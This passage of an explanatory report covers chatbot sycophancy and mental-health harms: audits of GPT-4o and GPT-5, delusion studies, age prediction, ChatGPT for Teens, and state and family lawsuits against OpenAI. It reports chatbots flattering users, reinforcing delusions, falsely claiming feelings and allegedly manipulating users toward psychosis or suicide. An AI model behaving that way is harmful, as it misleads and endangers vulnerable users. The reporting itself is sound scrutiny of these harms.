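GPT-5 was clearly better on the website, but it still flattered users more than it challenged them. The two models suggested outside help about equally often there. GPT-4o did so most at the fourth turn and less as the conversation went on, the weakening OpenAI had admitted, while GPT-5's referrals increased towards the end. Even then, a referral could have no effect. One simulated user kept typing while claiming to be in an ambulance and then in hospital, and GPT-5 kept responding as if nothing were wrong.

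The samples are small, the two graders agreed only moderately, and 20 turns is far fewer than Brooks's 5,000 exchanges. The results can also go out of date quickly. In August 2025 GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour through the API, but by October the balance had reversed. The change fits the improvement OpenAI reported that month, but an outsider who tested the model only once would have missed it.

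*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 589 excerpts from the real chats of 18 people who had experienced delusions, and scored what each model wrote next. GPT-4o produced delusional content in 50% of its replies and the later GPT-5.4 in 16%. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30% to 41%. GPT-5.4 also became more likely to go along with delusions as the history grew. OpenAI had said in October that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in long conversations. The two tests used different conversations and standards, but models evidently still became less safe as conversations grew longer.

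*Lost in Delusion* (2026), a study of simulated conversations, also supports Field's distinction between suicide safeguards and delusion safeguards. Every model failed less than 6% of the time when users were only distressed, but some smaller open-source models largely stopped intervening when the same distress was part of a delusion. In May 2026, OpenAI announced further changes to help ChatGPT detect risk that builds up gradually (*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, 2026).

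### How many people, and which people

Hill said she most wanted to find out next how large the problem was. Companies told her these were edge cases, and she suspected their own data held part of the answer. Five weeks after the episode, OpenAI released some of its data, estimating that in a given week 0.15% of users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* puts the first two groups at about 1.2 million and 560,000 people, based on more than 800 million weekly users.

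OpenAI called such conversations "extremely rare". They are a small share of the total, but their number is still large. The figures count people who show signs of distress and don't measure whether ChatGPT caused it or made it worse. Many people are suicidal or psychotic in any week, and some of them will be using ChatGPT. The company also warned that its estimates could change significantly, because a test for something rare can flag more healthy people than ill ones. Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes Adler's earlier concern that companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them.

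Prior illness may explain many of the worst cases. Both reporters discussed Alexander Taylor, a Florida man who fell in love with a persona called Juliet and came to believe that OpenAI had killed her. He died when he charged at police with a knife. Nolan notes that he had bipolar disorder and schizoaffective disorder. Even Brooks's case is disputed. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of his chats saw signs of a manic episode and thought his cannabis use was significant, but his therapist did not consider him psychotic.

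Hill answered that many of the people she interviewed had seemed stable and, as far as she knew, had no such history. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) cites evidence that a disproportionate number of cases are first episodes of psychosis. This weakens the objection but doesn't refute it, because a first episode can reveal a vulnerability nobody had noticed. The question matters less for designing safeguards than it does in court, where a family has to prove causation, because a product with hundreds of millions of users will reach many people who are already ill.

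Chatbots also help some people, as Hill acknowledged when she compared them to an interactive journal. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved more with a generative AI chatbot than on a waiting list. *On ChatGPT Psychosis and LLM Sycophancy*, a forum discussion, cites a peer-reviewed study in which 3% of the chatbot users interviewed volunteered that the bot had stopped them attempting suicide, though the study's data date from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. These benefits are a good reason not to ban emotional conversations outright, but they do not show that chatbots need to flatter users or falsely claim sentience to help them.

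### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

Hill told Field that GPT-4o linked all the stories she had been writing. OpenAI had removed it from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then reversed the decision within 24 hours after paying customers protested, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Field called the protesters a very vocal minority and accepted that OpenAI was trying to listen to its users, but asked "at what cost".

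The 2026 audit gives a rough idea of the danger of staying with GPT-4o, which scored more than three times as high as GPT-5 for reinforcing delusions when tested on the website. By late October OpenAI was rerouting sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. This should have reduced the danger for people who still used GPT-4o, but only when the software classified a conversation as sensitive.

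OpenAI finally withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer models now offered the warmth people had liked. The announcement did not mention delusions or the lawsuits. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were so attached to the model that they began building their own versions. Developers could still use the original through the API, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

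## October 2025 to December 2026: companions, sexual content, age checks and new lawsuits

*The AI sexting era has arrived*, Field's October 2025 issue of The Verge's newsletter The Stepback, covers people who use chatbots for romance and sex. Users had treated the chatbot Replika as a partner since 2017, and by 2023 others were getting Character.AI's characters to break the company's ban on sexual content. In the summer of 2025 Elon Musk's xAI began selling "companion" avatars to subscribers of its chatbot Grok. When The Verge tested one called Ani, the conversation quickly turned sexual. Then Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow "erotica for verified adults" in December, as OpenAI rolled out its age checks more fully.

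Field argued that a sexual chatbot that nearly always tells people what they want to hear could cause many problems, above all for minors and people in poor mental health. Her evidence was a set of cases, including Sewell Setzer's death and a local news investigation into Connecticut middle-school pupils' use of "AI boyfriend" apps. The cases show that minors reach these chatbots, but not how often they come to harm. She also called Setzer's death "recent" and dated it to "last February", but he had died 20 months earlier, in February 2024. His case is therefore weak evidence of how Character.AI's app behaved in the autumn of 2025.

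Field suspected that money explained Altman's announcement, though she said only "maybe", and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim. Grok's sexual features cost at least $30 a month, and OpenAI's executives had been telling reporters that the company would eventually have to make a profit. A couple of months earlier, Altman had said he was proud that OpenAI had not added a "sexbot avatar" to raise its numbers. His own explanation for the announcement was that OpenAI should "treat adult users like adults".

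Her practical questions were better. She asked how OpenAI would protect users in a mental-health crisis, and what would happen to someone whose chatbot partner lost its memory or changed personality after an update. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o four months later, some users tried to build their own copies of it.

### The Friend protest

That month Field also covered a protest in New York against Friend, a $129 pendant that listens to its wearer during the day and comments on what it hears. The device contains a microphone and a Bluetooth chip, and Google's Gemini writes its replies, according to Fortune (2025). Its maker had spent $1 million on 11,000 subway ads, though it had sold only about 3,000 pendants. New Yorkers covered many of the ads in graffiti.

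Field reported in *The Friend AI pendant’s creator publicized a ‘Friend protest’ in NYC* that protesters wrote on a Friend banner and tore up a paper cutout of the pendant while chanting "Get real friends". Friend's founder, Avi Schiffmann, posted pictures of the event and spoke to the crowd. He told The Verge that he had not helped plan it. The organisers said they had invited him and that he brought a film crew. Field updated the article after they contacted her with more details. Schiffmann's behaviour supports her conclusion that he preferred the hostility to being ignored.

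The story is evidence of how some New Yorkers felt about the advertising, but it includes no claim that the pendant had hurt anyone. KEYT reported that Schiffmann expects AI companions to become normal. Most American teenagers had tried one by the time of the protest.

### Adult mode and the problem of guessing ages

OpenAI missed Altman's December date. On 11 December, Field's colleague Jay Peters (2025) reported that Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, now expected adult mode in the first quarter of 2026 (*ChatGPT’s ‘adult mode’ is expected to debut in Q1 2026*). Simo said the company first wanted to improve its age prediction, which it was testing in some countries to see whether the software could identify teenagers without mistaking adults for them.

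Age prediction is one form of age assurance, the general term for ways of establishing a user's age. The simplest is to ask for a date of birth, but a child can lie. An identity document is far more reliable, but the user has to hand it over. Software can also estimate age from a photograph of a face. Age prediction estimates it from patterns that tend to distinguish younger users from older ones, such as the times of day when someone is active, without requiring an extra step from the user. OpenAI has said that it also considers how long the account has existed, how its use changes over time and what age the user gave.

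The estimate is a probability, so the company has to choose how high it must be before a user is treated as a child. A low threshold puts many adults under teenage rules, while a higher one gives more teenagers the adult version. Better software can reduce both errors at once.

Even accurate software would make many mistakes at ChatGPT's scale. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of its 800 million weekly users were minors, and the software correctly classified 90% of minors and 95% of adults. It would identify 36 million minors and miss 4 million. It would also classify 38 million adults as minors, so more than half of the people under teenage rules would be adults.

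The company is likely to hear much more about adults who lose features than about minors who get the adult version by mistake, because a 15-year-old in that position has little reason to complain. Complaints are a poor guide to how well the software protects children. Mistaking a minor for an adult also becomes more serious if the adult version includes erotica, which is a good reason for Simo's decision to wait.

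OpenAI began introducing age prediction in January 2026 and planned to extend it to the European Union some weeks later. Users whom the software classifies as under 18 automatically get extra protections. Misclassified adults can regain full access by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-verification company, according to LexisNexis. Particle.news noted in *OpenAI Puts ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ on Hold Indefinitely* that some adults had complained about being misclassified.

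An adult who doesn't want to accept a teenager's version of ChatGPT must give up some privacy to appeal, by sending a picture of their face to another company. People who use ChatGPT to talk about illness or sexuality may be especially unwilling to do that. Appeals that require identity documents are riskier. In October 2025, the chat service Discord said that a breach at one of its contractors might have exposed ID photographs of about 70,000 users, some of whom had submitted them to appeal decisions about their age.

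Adult mode did not arrive in the first quarter either. According to Android Authority's *OpenAI has some bad news for ChatGPT's horniest users* (2026), OpenAI postponed it in March 2026, saying it wanted to work on higher priorities first, such as the model's intelligence and personalisation. In *OpenAI’s adult mode will reportedly be smutty, not pornographic*, another of Field's colleagues, Jess Weatherbed, cited reports that the delay was instead because people inside the company were worried about moderation and protecting children. OpenAI later put the feature on hold with no new date. It still had none on 6 September, according to the Brazilian newspaper Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

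If the reports of internal worries are right, some OpenAI staff shared Field's concern about minors. The delay also complicates her suggestion about profit, because although OpenAI may well have hoped to make money from erotica, it was willing to postpone the feature.

### Character.AI's ban

Character.AI placed tighter limits on minors than OpenAI did. On 29 October 2025 Elissa Welle reported for The Verge that the company would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters by 25 November. Until then it would limit these chats to two hours a day and gradually lower the limit. Teenagers could still use the characters in other ways, such as making videos and stories. The company said it would identify minors by combining its own age-prediction model with outside services, including Persona.

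Both companies therefore depend on estimating age correctly, but they treat teenagers differently. OpenAI lets them keep talking to ChatGPT and restricts its replies, so even a correctly identified teenager relies on safeguards that can weaken in a long conversation. Character.AI stops teenagers from having long conversations. This is probably safer for a teenager like Sewell, whose trouble came from months of role-play, but it also gives teenagers a stronger reason to lie about their age or move to another app.

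Some research suggests that teenagers who use companion chatbots may find it hard to stop. Namvarpour and colleagues at Drexel University (2025) analysed 318 posts in a Reddit forum about Character.AI, all by people who said they were 13 to 17. Many had started using the app for emotional support or creative writing, then became so attached that it disrupted their sleep, schoolwork or friendships. Several described deleting the app and coming back. Those who stopped often said they had thought about the harm it was doing, gone back to seeing people in person or become fed up with the app's restrictions.

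The last of these reasons gives the ban some support, but the relapses suggest some teenagers would look for a substitute. The posts don't show how common such overreliance is, because the researchers relied on what anonymous users wrote about themselves, and teenagers who worry about their habits are more likely to post about them.

### California's law and ChatGPT for Teens

Two weeks before Character.AI announced its ban, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Senate Bill 243, a law on companion chatbots. According to Field's newsletter, operators must give clear notice that a companion chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might be misled into thinking it is human. Some operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. New York had already enacted a law on AI companions that May, but Field reported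 that the California bill's sponsor called his bill the first of its kind in the nation.

Field's summary left out the provisions that matter most for teenagers and their families. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. It must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for damages. Because the duties towards minors depend on what the operator knows, a company that never tries to find out its users' ages may have fewer duties. Age prediction makes it harder for a company to claim that it didn't know a user was a minor.

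Other reporters, officials and lawyers documented the teen version of ChatGPT and the lawsuits that followed. Feedbagel, a site that collects news feeds, lists some of Field's articles up to May 2026, many of them about Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, but the list is too short to show whether she also wrote about teen safety that year.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026 for users it identifies as 13 to 17. The company tightened limits on content about self-harm, violence, eating disorders, dangerous activities and sex, according to *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026). Alerts to parents with linked accounts now covered eating disorders too, although parents still could not read the conversations. ChatGPT could no longer suggest to teenagers that it had personal feelings for them.

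That last rule is close to what experts had told Hill all chatbots should do. Elgan took the launch as an admission that OpenAI knows how to make ChatGPT less harmful but chooses not to for adults. The criticism is fair for features of little value, such as false claims of affection, but weaker for the limits on content, since an adult may have good reasons to discuss violence or sex.

On 7 October Common Sense Media published tests of ChatGPT for Teens. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* that the group found guardrails OpenAI had promised were not working as described. According to Bonifacic (2026) in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, the group rated the product an unacceptable risk and said it had failed in five key areas. Common Sense Media had advised OpenAI on its first parental controls,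 which makes the verdict hard to dismiss as hostility to the company.

### The states sue

PolitiFact counted seven new suits against OpenAI in November 2025, brought by people who blamed ChatGPT for deaths or mental-health emergencies. State governments also filed suits in 2026.

| Date | Who sued | Defendant | Central allegations |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Kentucky | Character.AI | Put profits before children's safety; encouraged suicide and isolation |
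| June 2026 | Florida | OpenAI and Sam Altman | Deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability |
| 14 October 2026 | Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia | OpenAI | False claims of safety; use of children's data without proper consent |
| 17 November 2026 | Oregon | OpenAI | Misrepresented ChatGPT as safe for children |

Kentucky was the first state to sue Character.AI, according to the law firm Fuchsberg, and Florida was the first to sue OpenAI. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reported that Florida's complaint cites Adam Raine's death as an example of the danger to minors. The complaint also seeks to hold Altman personally liable. OpenAI said minors "need significant protection" and that it had put industry-leading protections in place, according to a statement quoted in Route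 Fifty's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026).

Bernard and Hendrix (2026) found in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states sued separately in their own courts, but that they share lawyers and large parts of their complaints are identical. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They describe its sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as ways to keep people using it. The complaints cover not only long emotional conversations but also dangerous medical advice, poor tax advice and AI agents that commit computer crimes.

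This approach spares the states some of the families' difficulties. Raine's parents have to prove that ChatGPT caused their son's death, while a state suing over deceptive marketing can focus on whether what OpenAI told consumers was true. Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, said that no specific incident in the state had prompted his suit, according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026). A case about the company's own statements also depends less on whether a chatbot's output is protected speech, a question Judge Conway left open in Florida.

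OpenAI will probably argue that its assurances were too general to mislead anyone. It has said, for instance, that keeping communities safe is a "top priority", and courts often treat such vague promises as ordinary promotion. More specific claims, such as those about how a parental alert works, are easier to test. Florida has also added claims of negligence and strict liability, which raise the question of causation again.

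The states modeled their approach on earlier social media litigation, which had won $942 million from Meta, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), from the newsletter Platformer. But 42 attorneys general had joined the 2023 litigation against Meta, while eight sued OpenAI in October, seven of them Republicans. Rayfield, a Democrat, made the effort look less partisan the following month. Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026) reported that the eight states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards.

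In its reply to the eight states, OpenAI said that it had built age-specific protections that many other AI products lack, and that "no system can be perfect". It also said it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry.

Oregon's 53-page complaint challenges those protections. OpenAI requires parental consent for users aged 13 to 17, but the state says the company often fails to confirm it. According to the complaint, teenagers can easily get around the safeguards in ChatGPT for Teens, and the product did not alert parents when a young user asked about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. OpenAI designed its alerts for a narrow set of high-risk situations, so it could answer that a question about suicide is not always an emergency. The state would then have to show that OpenAI had led parents to expect more. Oregon is asking for at least $2.035 billion. The state's announcement,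 *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (Duncan, 2026), quotes Rayfield accusing the company of "putting profits ahead of children’s safety". OpenAI did not immediately respond to OPB.

### New private suits

More families and users sued in the same week as the eight states. On 13 October a mother and her two children filed a proposed class action in federal court in California over OpenAI's collection of children's data. The next day the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and other lawyers filed four suits in San Francisco.

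One of them concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide. His family's lawyers say he had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause, according to Tech Justice Law (2026). They allege that over three months ChatGPT drew him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. His father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia", a Greek term for a life lived well, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions alone (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, 2026). The count indicates what the conversations were about, but not who introduced the idea or what ChatGPT said about it.

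If the family's account is accurate, OpenAI could not easily reuse its argument against the Raines, that their son had been suicidal for years before he used ChatGPT. The case would also be difficult for safeguards, because a discussion of Greek ethics looks like homework, and a rule strict enough to stop it would also stop a lot of ordinary schoolwork.

Two other plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, are adults who say months of manipulation by ChatGPT caused them to suffer psychosis. Their lawyers say that Hill wanted to communicate with a loved one who had died, and that Works wanted a reliable source of information. Both are recovering.

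The lawyers expected the Habib, Hill and Works suits to join the coordinated cases in San Francisco, which include the Raine family's suit. On 1 December 2026, KQED described the families in those cases as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.
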